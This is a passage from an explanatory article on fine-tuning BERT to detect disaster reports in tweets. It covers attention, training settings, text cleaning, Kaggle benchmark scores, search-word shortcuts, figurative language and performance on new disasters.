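The model then updates these numbers in 12 layers, using a calculation called attention. In each layer, every token gets three shorter lists, known as its query, key and value. To update "ablaze", the layer compares the query of "ablaze" with the key of every token by multiplying matching entries and adding them up. The resulting scores become shares that add up to 1, and the output for "ablaze" is the average of all the values, weighted by those shares. For all tokens at once, the formula is

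attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the length of a query. Softmax turns scores into shares by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose "sky" scores 2, "night" scores 1, "ablaze" itself scores 0, and the other words can be ignored. The shares are then 67%, 24% and 9%, so the output for "ablaze" comes mostly from "sky". In the tweet about the Brighton house fire it would come from words such as "home", "set" and "shot", and "ablaze" would end up with different numbers.

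The layer adds this output to the numbers "ablaze" already had and passes the sum through a small neural network. Each layer of the standard model runs the attention step 12 times in parallel, with different weights each time. The whole model has about 110 million weights. *I-AID* (2020), a system for finding actionable reports among disaster tweets, uses a model of this size. BERT-large has 24 layers, 1,024 numbers per token and 340 million weights.

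When BERT processes a word, its attention covers the words on both sides. *BERT* (2018), the Google paper that introduced the model, contrasts this with left-to-right models, which process each word without using the words after it. In "Ablaze last night, that sky", such a model would process "ablaze" without any information about the sky.

BERT's weights already have useful values before training on disaster labels begins. Google trained the model on about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia, hiding 15% of the word pieces at random and adjusting the weights to improve its predictions of them. Predicting the missing word in "firefighters found the house ___" requires different information from predicting it in "sunset left the sky ___", so the weights come to reflect how words are used in context. BERT also learnt to predict whether one sentence followed another in the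 original text.

To make a disaster classifier, researchers add one new layer that takes the final numbers of the classification token and produces two scores, one for "not a disaster" and one for "disaster". Softmax turns the two scores into probabilities. If the sunset tweet gets 1.2 and −0.8, its probability of being a disaster report is

e^(−0.8) / (e^(1.2) + e^(−0.8)) = 0.45 / 3.77 = 0.12

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier rejects the tweet. Whether 0.5 is a sensible threshold depends on how rare real reports are.

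### The loss, and the settings that matter

The new layer starts with random weights, so at first its answers are close to guesses. Fine-tuning corrects them by reducing the loss, the measure that Chong and colleagues used to find suspicious labels. Written out for two classes, it is known as cross-entropy:

loss = −[y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

Here *y* is the label, 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the predicted probability of a disaster. Only one half of the formula applies to any given tweet. For the Brighton house fire, which has the label 1, the loss depends on the prediction as follows:

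| Predicted probability of a disaster | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.95 (confident and right) | 0.05 |
| 0.50 (undecided) | 0.69 |
| 0.05 (confident and wrong) | 3.00 |

The loss for the confident wrong answer is nearly 60 times the loss for the confident right one, so the tweets that the model gets badly wrong influence training most. Label errors do damage in the same way, because if a worker had labelled the sunset tweet as a disaster, training would push the weights towards that answer.

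The training program goes through the tweets in small batches. After each batch, it calculates how every weight affected the average loss and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. With batches of 32, one pass over the 7,613 Kaggle training tweets takes 238 steps.

The learning rate sets the size of those steps. Google's researchers tried four rates between 2e-5 (0.00002) and 5e-5 for each task and kept the best. *Categorization of tweets for damages* (Malik, Younas and colleagues, 2024) tested six rates on tweets about damage from seven disasters. Training could fail completely at 3e-5, 5e-5 and 3e-4, and 2e-5 worked best. A low rate also limits catastrophic forgetting, in which large changes to the weights erase what the model learnt in pre-training. The usual settings have changed little since 2018. *Coping in Crisis* (2026), a study of Turkish tweets about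 the 2023 earthquake, also used 2e-5, with at most five passes over 350 training tweets.

Too few passes through the training tweets leave the model undertrained, and too many lead it to memorise them. Google's researchers used three passes, and Malik and colleagues settled on four. To prevent this, researchers often hold back some labelled tweets as a validation set and stop training when the model's score on them no longer improves.

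The random seed sets the starting weights of the new layer and the order in which the model sees the tweets. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) trained BERT-large 2,100 times across four standard language tasks, changing only the seeds within each task. Scores typically varied by 6 to 10 points on the three tasks with between 2,500 and 8,600 training examples, but by only 0.3 points on the fourth, which had 67,000. Part of the spread on the smaller tasks came from some runs that failed, doing little better than always giving the most common answer.

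Kaggle's training file is about as big as the largest of those three smaller sets, so a score from a single run on it needs some caution. On one task, the best run scored 77.3, compared with 70.0 in an earlier publication that used the same model. That seven-point gain from trying many seeds is larger than BERT's lead over word counts on the Kaggle data. Comparing one model's best run with another's only run can therefore be misleading, and an average over several seeds is fairer.

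Researchers disagree about why some fine-tuning runs fail. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) tested the two usual explanations, catastrophic forgetting and small training sets, and found that neither accounted for the failures. It traced them to vanishing gradients, where the corrections to the weights become too small for the model to learn anything. A low learning rate may therefore help for a different reason from the one usually given. Test scores also differed noticeably among models with the same training loss.

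### What cleaning can destroy

Cleaning the text suits classifiers that rely on word counts, because it merges different forms of the same word and removes items that occur only once. However, BERT can use much of the information that cleaning removes.

One Kaggle tweet reads "13,000 people receive #wildfires evacuation orders in California". Malik and colleagues list removing hashtags, numbers and punctuation among their cleaning steps. If this removes the word as well as the # sign, the tweet becomes "people receive evacuation orders in california", which gives neither the type of disaster nor its scale. In *Comparing BERT against traditional machine learning text classification*, González-Carvajal and Garrido-Merchán (2020) replaced every hashtag with the word "hashtag", which also loses "wildfires". Zisad and colleagues removed the # sign but kept the word, which preserves the type of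 disaster.

Le removed emoji, although a laughing face can be the only sign that a post is a joke. Malik and colleagues replaced each emoji with a description in words, which keeps the information but can add a disaster word to a harmless post. For example, "this album" followed by a flame emoji becomes "this album fire".

Capitals can show that a word is a name. Gani and Chalaguine quote a Kaggle tweet about an X-Men film in which "Storm" is a character and "Apocalypse" is part of the title. In lower case, these words mean a weather event and the end of the world. The tweet is labelled "disaster", so the worker who labelled it may have missed the clue as well.

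Le also removed stop words, the very common words that many word-counting systems drop. Lists of stop words often include "not", and without that word, "the house is not on fire" and "the house is on fire" become the same post.

These losses barely affect the average score. When Gani and Chalaguine cleaned the tweets for their word-counting classifier, its accuracy fell by 0.01. BERT reached an accuracy of 0.838 on their raw tweets, compared with 0.836 when González-Carvajal and Garrido-Merchán blanked out every hashtag. Because these two results come from separate runs, comparing them can't reveal a small effect from removing hashtags. An agency still has reason to keep hashtags, since a hashtag may be the only part of a post that names the event.

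### Scores on the competition's test tweets

The most comparable results come from people who submitted predictions for Kaggle's hidden test tweets. In 2020, González-Carvajal and Garrido-Merchán scored 0.836 with BERT and 0.776 with H2O AutoML, a program that trains many classical models on TF-IDF values and picks or combines the best of them.

Those two scores probably cover only part of the test file. They match 818 and 759 correct answers out of 978 tweets to all five published decimals, and 978 is 30% of the file. With a sample that size, chance alone can move a score by about 2.3 points either way, so the lead of 59 tweets is real but its exact size is uncertain.

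Gani and Chalaguine found a smaller lead for BERT in 2022 because their baseline was better. Logistic regression on word counts scored 0.801, and BERT scored 0.838. On 3,263 tweets, that is about 530 errors for BERT, roughly a fifth fewer than the 650 for logistic regression. Gani and Chalaguine argued that this gain might not justify the cost of the graphics processor BERT needs. They also cite a 2021 study by Chanda in which the best pre-BERT neural network scored 0.809.

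| Year | Classifier | Score | Test tweets | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Automated classical models | 0.776 | Kaggle's hidden test | González-Carvajal and Garrido-Merchán |
| 2020 | BERT | 0.836 | Kaggle's hidden test | González-Carvajal and Garrido-Merchán |
| 2022 | Word counts, logistic regression | 0.801 | Kaggle's hidden test | Gani and Chalaguine |
| 2022 | BERT | 0.838 | Kaggle's hidden test | Gani and Chalaguine |
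| 2023 | DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.846 | Kaggle's hidden test | Wittmann |
| 2022 | BERT-large | 0.887 (F1) | 15% of the training file | Le |
| 2025 | TF-IDF, logistic regression | 0.82 | 20% of about 10,000 tweets | Zisad and colleagues |
| 2025 | BERT | 0.91 | 20% of about 10,000 tweets | Zisad and colleagues |

### Why some published scores are higher

The scores well above 0.85 in the table come from test sets that the researchers made themselves.

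Le held back 15% of the training file, about 1,100 tweets, and got an F1 of 0.887 on them. Along with other settings, Le tuned the random number that decides which tweets are held back. Some selections are easier than others by chance, so trying ten selections and keeping the best would typically add about 1.5 points without improving the classifier.

The highest figure, 0.91, is harder to explain. Zisad and colleagues split "over 10,000" labelled tweets into 80% for training and 20% for testing. Kaggle gives out labels for only 7,613 tweets, so the rest must have come from elsewhere, most likely the file CrowdFlower published. A random split also puts near-copies of the same headline in both the training and test sets. Zisad and colleagues removed duplicates before stripping out links and user names, so tweets that differed only in a link would have become identical.

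Near-copies would raise any model's score, but Zisad and colleagues found very uneven results on the same test tweets. BERT scored 0.91, and DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of it, scored 0.90. RoBERTa, a later version of BERT pre-trained for longer on more text, scored 0.84, and DeBERTa scored 0.83, barely above logistic regression. With 2,000 test tweets, a seven-point gap is too large to be explained by which tweets happened to be chosen. Differences in tuning or random seeds could explain it. Until someone gets a score close to 0.91 on the hidden test tweets, about 0.84 is a safer estimate for BERT.

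*An efficient method for disaster tweets classification* (Dharrao, Aadithyanarayanan and colleagues, 2024) has the opposite problem, a baseline that is too weak. It reports an accuracy of 0.83 for a model that combines BERT's numerical representations of tweets with a convolutional network, a type of neural network that looks for short patterns of words. Its logistic regression reached only 0.53, an apparent gain of 30 points for BERT, but other researchers get about 0.80 with logistic regression. Two of the paper's other networks had an accuracy of 0.57 and an F1 of 0.36, which is what a program gets by putting every tweet in a class that holds 57% of them, and the logistic regression did worse than that. The paper also uses a different collection of disaster tweets from Kaggle, so its 0.83 isn't directly comparable with the competition scores.

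High scores on other collections need the same check. Malik and colleagues report a macro-F1 of up to 0.95 for separating damage reports from other tweets, but they trained on 80% of the tweets from each of seven disasters and tested on the remaining 20%. The classifier's training data therefore included the names, places and damage of every disaster in the test, an advantage it would not have in a new disaster.

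### What later models added

On Kaggle's hidden test, Wittmann's DeBERTa-v3-large scored less than one point higher than BERT, a difference of about 26 tweets that could be chance. In a larger comparison that did not include the Kaggle data, *CrisisTransformers*, Lamsal, Read and Karunasekera (2023) fine-tuned seven existing models and eight versions of their own on 18 labelled collections, with five runs for each combination. Most of the collections concern disasters or disease.

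Their own models have the same design as BERT but were pre-trained on crisis tweets. One started from random weights, one from the weights of RoBERTa and one from those of BERTweet, which other researchers had pre-trained on general tweets. The eight versions are copies saved at different points in the training, which took two months on six graphics processors.

| Collection | BERT | BERTweet | RoBERTa | Best CrisisTransformers version |
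|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrisisMMD, 6 categories | 0.673 | 0.660 | 0.689 | 0.692 |
| CrisisLex, 6 categories | 0.730 | 0.757 | 0.760 | 0.766 |
| CrisisNLP, 8 categories | 0.778 | 0.787 | 0.792 | 0.793 |
| Figurative or literal health reports, 3 categories | 0.875 | 0.901 | 0.890 | 0.904 |
| Opinions on COVID-19 vaccines, 3 categories | 0.520 | 0.589 | 0.581 | 0.712 |
| SWDM2013 (346 tweets), 4 categories | 0.650 | 0.657 | 0.768 | 0.851 |

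The figures are macro-F1 scores. RoBERTa beat BERT on all 18 collections, so BERT's seven-point lead in the test by Zisad and colleagues seems even less typical. RoBERTa led by one to three points on the three large disaster collections at the top of the table. *Multi-Stakeholder Disaster Insights from Social Media Using Large Language Models* compared five models on nine types of disaster event and also found RoBERTa the best.

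Lamsal and colleagues report that CrisisTransformers did better than existing models on every collection. That is true of the best of its eight versions on each collection, but the best version varies. On both CrisisMMD and CrisisNLP, seven of the eight scored below RoBERTa. Averaged over all 18 collections, BERT scored 0.74, BERTweet 0.76, RoBERTa 0.78 and the best single version of CrisisTransformers 0.80. That version started from RoBERTa's weights and made one pass over the crisis tweets, so an agency might get much of the benefit with far less than two months of computing.

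Pre-training on crisis tweets added less than one point to RoBERTa's score on the three large disaster collections, but 13 points on opinions about COVID-19 vaccines, probably because much of the pre-training text came from a collection of more than a billion tweets about the pandemic. The gain on SWDM2013 was also large, but that collection is so small that its test scores depend on a few dozen tweets. Some of the pre-training text came from the CrisisNLP archive, so it may have included some of the test tweets, though without their labels.

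The collection of figurative and literal health reports is the closest of the 18 to the Kaggle task, because it also requires a model to separate literal from figurative uses of the same words. On this collection, the best version of CrisisTransformers beat BERT by three points but beat BERTweet, which had no crisis-specific training, by only 0.3 points. Pre-training on ordinary tweets may therefore account for most of the improvement over BERT in telling literal from figurative posts.

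## Why does ambiguous language mislead the classifier?

BERT gets about one in six of the competition's test tweets wrong, even though its attention layers can use the words around "ablaze". Some of those tweets have wrong labels, and others don't contain the words that would make their meaning clear. In the training data, the search word used to find a tweet often predicts its label, so a model can do well on the test without learning much about context.

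### Kinds of misleading post

These tweets come from the Kaggle training file, except the nuclear alert headline, which is from a similar set of labelled tweets from January 2020.

| Kind | Tweet | Label | Likely error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | "Cramer: Iger's 3 words that wrecked Disney's stock" | 0 | False alarm |
| Exaggeration | "My phone looks like it was in a car ship airplane accident" | 0 | False alarm |
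| Joke or sarcasm | "If I get run over by an ambulance am I lucky?" | 0 | False alarm |
| Name of a product, band, film or game | "Tried orange aftershock today. My life will never be the same" | 0 | Missed reports of real aftershocks |
| Scripture or fiction | "Omg if Cain dies i will be an emotional wreck #emmerdale" | 1 | False alarm |
| Anniversary | "Bombing of Hiroshima 1945" | 1 | False alarm |
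| Drill or false alert | "False nuclear alert shows Canadians are on their own in case of disaster" | 1 | False alarm |
| Policy or legal news | "Strict liability in the context of an airplane accident" | 1 | False alarm |

The last four tweets are labeled 1 (disaster), so flagging them counts as correct in the test, even though the alerts would be useless to a duty officer. The first four are labeled 0, and a classifier has to learn to reject them.

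Metaphor and exaggeration are often easier to classify, because the writer usually names the thing that has been "wrecked". In the Kaggle data it is a sleeping schedule, a stomach, somebody's emotions or a share price. Jokes can contain fewer clues. In one tweet labelled 0, the writer asks a YouTube performer "you ok? Need a ambulance" and then laughs. Without the laugh, the tweet would look like concern for an injured person. Sarcasm can also hide a real event. Another tweet is a sarcastic response to a headline about a lost airliner, but it is labelled 1 because the airliner really was lost.

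Names are harder, because the rest of the sentence may also suit a disaster. "Aftershock was the most terrifying best roller coaster I've ever been on" contains both a seismic term and "terrifying". Buyers of the card game Exploding Kittens post about boxes that are "ready to explode". Fiction causes similar trouble. A second viewer's "emotional wreck" tweet about the British soap opera *Emmerdale* is labelled 0, which contradicts the label on the first viewer's tweet.

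Posts about anniversaries, drills and policy news use disaster words literally, but they are useless to a responder because they don't report a current disaster. The Hiroshima tweet probably appears because CrowdFlower collected its tweets around the 70th anniversary of the bombing, on 6 August 2015. Several other tweets mention dates in the week before the anniversary. A message about a drill can differ from one about a real emergency by one or two words, such as "exercise only" at the end of a message about a fire.

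### What the search words teach a model

Kaggle's numbering follows the search words, and the numbers for "aftershock", "airplane accident", "wreckage" and "wrecked" each cover a block of exactly 50. CrowdFlower therefore seems to have kept about 50 tweets for each word, however often people use it. Between 34 and 39 of each 50 are in the training file. Counting the labels under these words, and under the first part of "ambulance", gives very different rates:

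| Search word | Training tweets | Labelled disaster | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| wreckage | 39 | 39 | 100% |
| airplane accident | 35 | 30 | 86% |
| ambulance (first 29 tweets) | 29 | 15 | 52% |
| wrecked | 39 | 3 | 8% |
| aftershock | 34 | 0 | 0% |

All 39 "wreckage" tweets are about the same piece of wing from Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, which washed up on Réunion, and 24 of them repeat almost the same headline. Eight of the "wrecked" tweets repeat the headline about Disney's stock. Of the three "wrecked" tweets labelled as disasters, one is about a destroyed home and another is about a car hit by a train. The third reads "Did you get wrecked again?", and its label looks like an error.

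None of the 34 "aftershock" tweets is about an earthquake. Some advertise a dubstep track, a film or a book on the next financial crisis, and others mention video-game players with "aftershock" in their user names. Twelve, mostly motivational quotations, don't contain the word, perhaps because the search matched the sender's name.

A program could label each tweet using only its search word, by choosing the more common label for that word. It would correctly label 139 of the 147 tweets (95%) under "wreckage", "airplane accident", "wrecked" and "aftershock", but would do no better than guessing on the "ambulance" tweets.

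A classifier that learns from labelled text can pick up much the same rule. In a word-counting classifier, a rough estimate of the weight that such data would give a search word is

weight = log((disaster tweets + 1) / (other tweets + 1))

This gives weights of log(40/1) = 3.7 for "wreckage" and log(1/35) = −3.6 for "aftershock". If no other word counted, a post containing "wreckage" would get a probability of 98%, and one containing "aftershock" 3%. A post such as "clearing up the wreckage of last night's party" would be a false alarm unless its other words lowered the total by 3.7. The report "another aftershock, part of the ceiling is down" would be missed unless its other words added 3.6. Real classifiers learn smaller weights with the same signs, because their training methods penalise large weights and because other words account for part of the effect.

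These rates depend on what was in the news when CrowdFlower ran its searches. Puerto Rico had a series of earthquakes in January 2020, and tweets from that month with the headline "Puerto Rico hit by another 5.9 magnitude aftershock" are labeled 1. *Disaster Tweets*, a set of more than 11,000 tweets made to extend the Kaggle data, was collected on 14 January 2020. Its topics include the eruption of the Taal volcano in the Philippines, bushfires in Australia and Iran's downing of flight PS752. Training on both sets would make a classifier rely less on some shortcuts, but a set collected in one day will introduce others.

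The competition score can't reveal the problem. Eleven numbers are missing from the "wreckage" block in the training file, and those tweets are almost certainly in the test file. Most are probably about the same piece of wing, so a model would label them correctly whether it treats "wreckage" as proof of a disaster, recognises "MH370", or has learnt how people report a plane crash. Only the third approach would work on the next crash.

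### How much does BERT rely on the shortcut?

BERT's pre-training should make it rely less on search words than a word-counting model does. Chanda (2021), in *Efficacy of BERT embeddings on predicting disaster from Twitter data*, compared two versions of a neural network on the Kaggle data. One used GloVe, which gives each word the same numbers in every sentence, and the other used BERT.

The GloVe version treated a tweet by somebody "just accident prone" as a disaster report, and also one about meeting a woman "by accident". The BERT version rejected both. BERT also found "Schoolgirl attacked in Seaton Delaval park by 'pack of animals'", which GloVe missed, probably because the tweet has no typical disaster word. These are only a few chosen examples. Over the whole test file, accuracy was 0.831 with BERT and 0.809 with GloVe, a difference of about 70 tweets out of 3,263.

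Error analyses of related tasks suggest that BERT-type models still rely heavily on surface cues. *Detecting Perceived Emotions in Hurricane Disasters* (2020) examined 200 of a BERT model's errors in judging the emotion in hurricane tweets:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Words, punctuation or sentence form | 45% |
| Not enough context in the tweet | 24% |
| Names of people or organisations | 15% |
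| Labels on which people could reasonably differ | 10% |
| Unknown | 6% |

For example, the model treated the exclamation marks in "pls be safe everyone!!!!" as a sign of positive emotion, although the writer was worried. The shares may differ for disaster reports, since a tweet's emotion is often less explicit than its subject.

Models trained to find metaphors make a similar mistake. In *Meta4XNLI* (2024), a study of English and Spanish, a Spanish model wrongly marked "apoyo" (support) and "tensión" (tension) as metaphors. Those words were mostly or always metaphors in its training data. It also missed the metaphor in "ola" (wave) in pandemic texts, because its training data never used the word metaphorically. A disaster classifier trained only on posts where "aftershock" is the name of a drink or a song could likewise miss a report of a real aftershock.

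A direct test would change only the disaster word and measure how much the classifier's probability moves. For example, a researcher could replace "ablaze" with "on fire" in the Brighton house fire tweet, or with "glowing" in the sunset tweet. Since the meaning stays the same, a large change would show that the model depends on the word itself. No published study appears to have done this with the Kaggle data.

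*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) ran a similar test on another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It replaced metaphors with literal wording, for example "muse" with "model". Across five datasets, Qwen2.5-72B, a large language model from Alibaba, went from a right answer to a wrong one on 5% to 12% of all the sentence pairs. Some of these changes may come from paraphrases that altered the meaning slightly, and the count leaves out any pairs that went from wrong to right. Even so, a much larger model than BERT can change its answer when only the wording changes.

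Spiliopoulou, Medina Maza and colleagues (2020), in *Event-Related Bias Removal for Real-time Disaster Events*, tried to stop a classifier from relying on a related shortcut, the place names and other details of past disasters. They trained a network on 18,283 labelled tweets to identify critical ones, and trained a second part of it to predict which disaster each tweet came from. During training, they reversed the corrections that the second part sent back to the layers both parts shared, so these layers became less useful for identifying the disaster while still learning to identify critical tweets.

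Each test used a disaster that was absent from the training data. With word representations from BERT, the method raised the F1 for critical tweets from 0.35 to 0.42 on floods and by about 0.02 on earthquakes and typhoons, but lowered it from 0.26 to 0.25 on attacks, a mixed group of shootings, bombings and explosions. The gain on floods suggests that the ordinary model had relied on details of earlier floods. The scores remained low, though, so other difficulties matter more. The method also does not address figurative language.

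### Real reports without disaster words

Someone who writes "water is up to the stairs" is reporting a flood without using the word, so the post may not get past the keyword filter.

*CrisiSense-RAG* (2026) describes a system for assessing disaster damage that used a keyword filter to cut about 24 million tweets from Hurricane Harvey to 458,453. The filter kept only tweets that contained at least one of 22 allowed words, such as "flood", "trapped" and "creek", and none of 24 blocked words, such as "love", "heart" and "tears". It would discard "Water is up to the stairs" because it has no allowed word, and "trapped on the roof, we love you all" because it contains "love".

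The researchers chose the blocked words to remove music promotion, political comment, advertising and sports talk that used the storm's name or hashtags. They picked the words by looking at irrelevant tweets that had passed the filter, which shows which false alarms to remove but not how many real reports the new words also remove. That loss may be acceptable when a system estimates damage across a whole area from many posts, but it matters far more to a team looking for people to rescue.

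Misspellings cause losses too. To, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *On Identifying Disaster-Related Tweets*, found "#eathquake", "#eartquake" and "#earrhquake" among the hashtags people used. A search for "#earthquake" misses all three, but a search for "quake" anywhere in a hashtag finds them. A looser search also finds irrelevant hashtags, as when "fire" matches "#fireworks", so To and colleagues paid people to check the results. The number of hashtags that survived the check varied by disaster:

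| Disaster | Hashtags containing a disaster word | Left after checking |
|---|---|---|
| Napa earthquake | 300 | 108 |
| California wildfire | 318 | 149 |
| New York storm | 832 | 705 |

More than half of the earthquake and wildfire hashtags were irrelevant, compared with about 15% of the storm hashtags, so a single rule for all disasters will produce very different numbers of false alarms from one type to another. To and colleagues report that their longer lists found up to 80% more relevant tweets than ordinary keyword matching. This figure is less certain than the hashtag counts because they had no complete set of human labels. Even the longer lists missed a tweet about the Napa earthquake that reported "a lot of shaking in SF but no damage".

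The classifier also has few chances to learn from understated reports. CrowdFlower searched by disaster word, so the training file has very few real reports without one. The test file has few as well, so missing them hardly affects the score.

Another reason many word-counting systems miss slang and misspellings is that they leave out rare words. Gani and Chalaguine deleted words that occurred only once or twice in the training tweets. Chanda found that 15,124 of the 21,940 distinct words in the cleaned training file (69%) occurred only once, and left them out of the word-counting models. BERT's tokeniser instead splits such words into pieces and keeps the pieces. If "quake" is one of the pieces of "earrhquake", the model can still use it, but a split in another place may leave pieces that have little to do with earthquakes.

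People close to a disaster may have less reason to name it, because everyone around them already knows what happened. Morstatter, Lubold and colleagues compared tweets from inside and outside the areas affected by the Boston Marathon bombing and Hurricane Sandy (*Finding Eyewitness Tweets During Crises*, 2014). The phrase "I'm safe" was a strong sign that a tweet about the bombing came from inside the affected area. For Sandy, "evacuation zone" suggested that a tweet came from inside, while "hurricane" followed by a comma suggested that it came from outside. Morstatter and colleagues suggest that people elsewhere were discussing the storm in general.

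Their classifier used words, pairs of words and some grammatical patterns, and reached an F1 of 0.83 for Boston and 0.88 for Sandy. Half the tweets in each test came from the affected area, so flagging every tweet would have scored 0.67. A classifier can therefore learn how eyewitnesses write if it has examples of their posts, but training data collected by keyword, such as Kaggle's, contain few posts in which eyewitnesses leave out the obvious word.

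### What a single post leaves out

Some posts are ambiguous even to a careful human reader. In the Kaggle dataset, tweets reading "waiting for an ambulance" and "Sirens everywhere!" are labeled 0 (not a real disaster), as is one from somebody who heard "a really loud bang" while everyone else was asleep. Any of these could be the first report of an emergency. A tweet saying that "a gas thing just exploded" and that the street smells of gas is labeled 1 (a real disaster) because the writer names the cause.

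Five kinds of missing information would often settle the matter:

- **Time.** The Kaggle file has no dates. Flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014, and the tweets about its wing came 17 months later. Without the date, the headline could pass for news of a fresh crash.
- **Place.** About two thirds of the training tweets have a location, but the senders typed it themselves. Entries include "Happily Married with 2 kids" and "Click the link below, okay".
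- **Thread.** "The shooting or the airplane accident" makes sense only as a reply to something.
- **Image.** A tweet that says only "coleslaw #wrecked" has a link, probably to a photo that would explain it.
- **Author.** "I had a airplane accident" would be unlikely from an account that posts jokes, and serious from a pilot.

Giving a model more context does not always help. McDaniel, Scheele and Liu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Classification of Crisis Tweets Using Instruction-Finetuned Large Language Models*, asked three LLMs whether tweets in the merged CrisisBench collection were informative. GPT-4o's F1 for informative tweets fell from 0.860 to 0.837 when they added the type of disaster under way. For the tweets that have images, adding the images changed its F1 from 0.876 to 0.870. The other two models' scores also changed very little.

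This is weak evidence about ambiguous posts. Researchers gathered most of the CrisisBench tweets during known disasters, so the subject was often clear from the text. Knowing that there is a flood somewhere is also little help in judging whether a particular writer is in it. McDaniel and colleagues did not test threads, earlier posts by the same author or exact times, which would help more with posts like "waiting for an ambulance".

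### When people disagree too

People usually agree on whether a word is literal or figurative. In *Figurative Usage Detection of Symptom Words to Improve Personal Health Mention Detection* (2019), two people labeled about 200 tweets containing "cough" or "breath". They agreed on 94% of the tweets (kappa 0.88), and both judged 53% to be figurative. HumAID's workers agreed much less often on the type of disaster information in a tweet. The tasks differ in many ways, including the number of possible answers, but the results suggest that metaphor is not the main reason people disagree about disaster labels.

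People seem to disagree more often about what should count as a disaster report than about what a post means. The Kaggle labels are split on the FedEx headline about bioterror germs, although its meaning is clear. Settling whether a change in company policy is a disaster report would require a written rule rather than added details such as a date, a place or a photo.

McDaniel and colleagues found a similar problem in CrisisBench. They reread 75 tweets labelled "affected individual" either officially or by the LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which. Their judgements matched the official label on 29% of the tweets and Claude's answer on 76%. The official labels matched less often partly because one of the collections merged into CrisisBench had counted personal updates as "affected individual", but CrisisBench has a separate category for them.

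These cases need different remedies. An agency can classify posts like "waiting for an ambulance" more accurately by storing the thread, the time and the author's recent posts. For policy news and anniversaries, it has to decide which posts it wants to see and label its training posts accordingly.

CrowdFlower's original file could help to separate classifier mistakes from doubtful labels, because it includes a confidence score for each label, which Kaggle left out. When To and colleagues trained only on tweets with a score of 100%, they gave the classifier cleaner examples but removed the hard ones. It would be more useful to report a classifier's accuracy separately for tweets with full confidence and for the rest. If most errors fell in the second group, better models would have little left to gain on this dataset.

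### Adding a figurative-language detector

One possible remedy is to add a second program that recognises figurative posts. The study of "cough" and "breath" tested two ways of doing this, though for health reports rather than disasters. It used 5,837 tweets about six conditions, including cancer, strokes and depression, and the main task was to pick out those in which people reported their own illness or that of someone they knew.

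The detector needed no labelled examples. It made a list of words related to the symptom or disease and measured how similar the rest of the tweet was to that list, on a scale from 0 to 1. It classed the use as figurative if the score was below 0.2. On the labelled "cough" and "breath" tweets, it reached an F1 of 0.76.

The first design used the detector as a filter and rejected every tweet it judged figurative. The second passed the detector's verdict, along with some grammatical features, to the health classifier as extra input. Averaged over seven types of word representation, the filter lowered the F1 by 4.8 points and the extra input raised it by 2.2 points. The results with GloVe show what happened:

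| Design | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health classifier alone | 68.7% | 50.7% | 57.1% |
| With the detector as a filter | 67.9% | 43.3% | 51.5% |
| With the detector's output as extra input | 66.7% | 53.5% | 58.3% |

A filter of this kind can only remove flagged posts, so it can't raise recall and is worth having only if it removes mostly false alarms. For every 100 real health reports, the classifier alone flagged about 74 tweets, of which 51 were real. With the filter, it flagged about 64, of which 43 were real. So roughly three quarters of the tweets the filter discarded were real reports.

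The general condition follows from the F1 formula, which can also be written as

F1 = 2 × reports found / (posts flagged + real reports)

Discarding some of the posts a classifier flags raises its F1 only if the share of real reports among the discarded posts is less than half the current F1. In the health study that limit was about 29%, but 74% of the posts the filter discarded were real reports. For a disaster classifier with an F1 of 0.80 the limit is 40%, so more than 60% of the discarded posts would have to be false alarms.

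The detector's errors may come from its design. It treated a tweet as figurative if it contained few health words besides the name of the illness, but people often report an illness in everyday language. This problem appears in the error analysis for strokes and heart attacks. A disaster detector built the same way would probably reject "the fire is at our back fence", because the other words have little to do with fires.

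The gain from the extra input may have come from the added grammatical features or the larger network as much as from recognising figurative use. A figurative-language detector should mainly reduce false alarms, but precision fell slightly and recall rose with all seven word representations. With GloVe, false alarms rose from about 23 to 27 for every 100 real reports. A comparison using the same network with a random figurative label would have helped to separate these possible causes.

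The study suggests trying the method on disaster posts and gives "my heart is on fire" as an example, but there appears to be no published test of this. Results could be better today, because models pre-trained on tweets, such as those Lamsal and colleagues compared, separate figurative from literal health reports well. However, those models were trained on labelled examples, which the 2019 detector did not have. A similar detector for disasters would need tweets labelled as literal or figurative, with examples of both for each search word. The Kaggle file doesn't contain both for "wreckage" or "aftershock". Even a perfect detector of figurative language would not filter out posts about anniversaries, false alerts and policy news, because they use disaster words literally.

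## Does a good test score carry over to the next disaster?

A classifier usually performs worse on a disaster that was not in its training data. Suppose a county fine-tunes BERT on tweets about past earthquakes, and then a river floods. In the earthquake tweets, "magnitude", "epicentre", "rubble" and the names of the damaged towns marked real reports. The flood tweets name other towns and use words such as "levee" and "sandbags". Some residents use local words, such as "beck" for a stream in northern England, where a post might say "the beck is over the wall". The topics change too, because an earthquake comes without warning, while a flood can produce days of forecasts, evacuation notices and road closures before anybody needs rescue. Researchers call this kind of difference between the training posts and the posts a model later classifies "domain shift".

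A classifier's performance would drop even from one earthquake to another. Spiliopoulou and colleagues give the example of a model trained on data from an earthquake in Los Angeles and then used on a new one in Seattle. The place names, damage and times would all differ, so those from Los Angeles would be useless as clues.

The mix of topics can change greatly between disasters. In *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events* (2025), Seeberger, Freisinger and colleagues sorted the events from NIST's emergency-tweet track by date and trained on the earlier ones. About 40% of the training tweets contained sentiment, sympathy or discussion, compared with 10% of the test tweets, which came from later events. A model that had learnt the earlier proportion would overestimate how common such tweets were in the later events.

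### From one collection to another

Alam and colleagues, who merged eight collections into CrisisBench, trained BERT on English tweets from one collection and tested it on English tweets from another. The only task was to classify each tweet as informative or not. The scores are weighted F1, the average of the F1 for each class, weighted by class size.

| Training tweets | Score on CrisisLex | Score on CrisisNLP |
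|---|---|---|
| CrisisLex | 0.949 | 0.698 |
| CrisisNLP | 0.749 | 0.833 |
| All eight collections | 0.940 | 0.825 |

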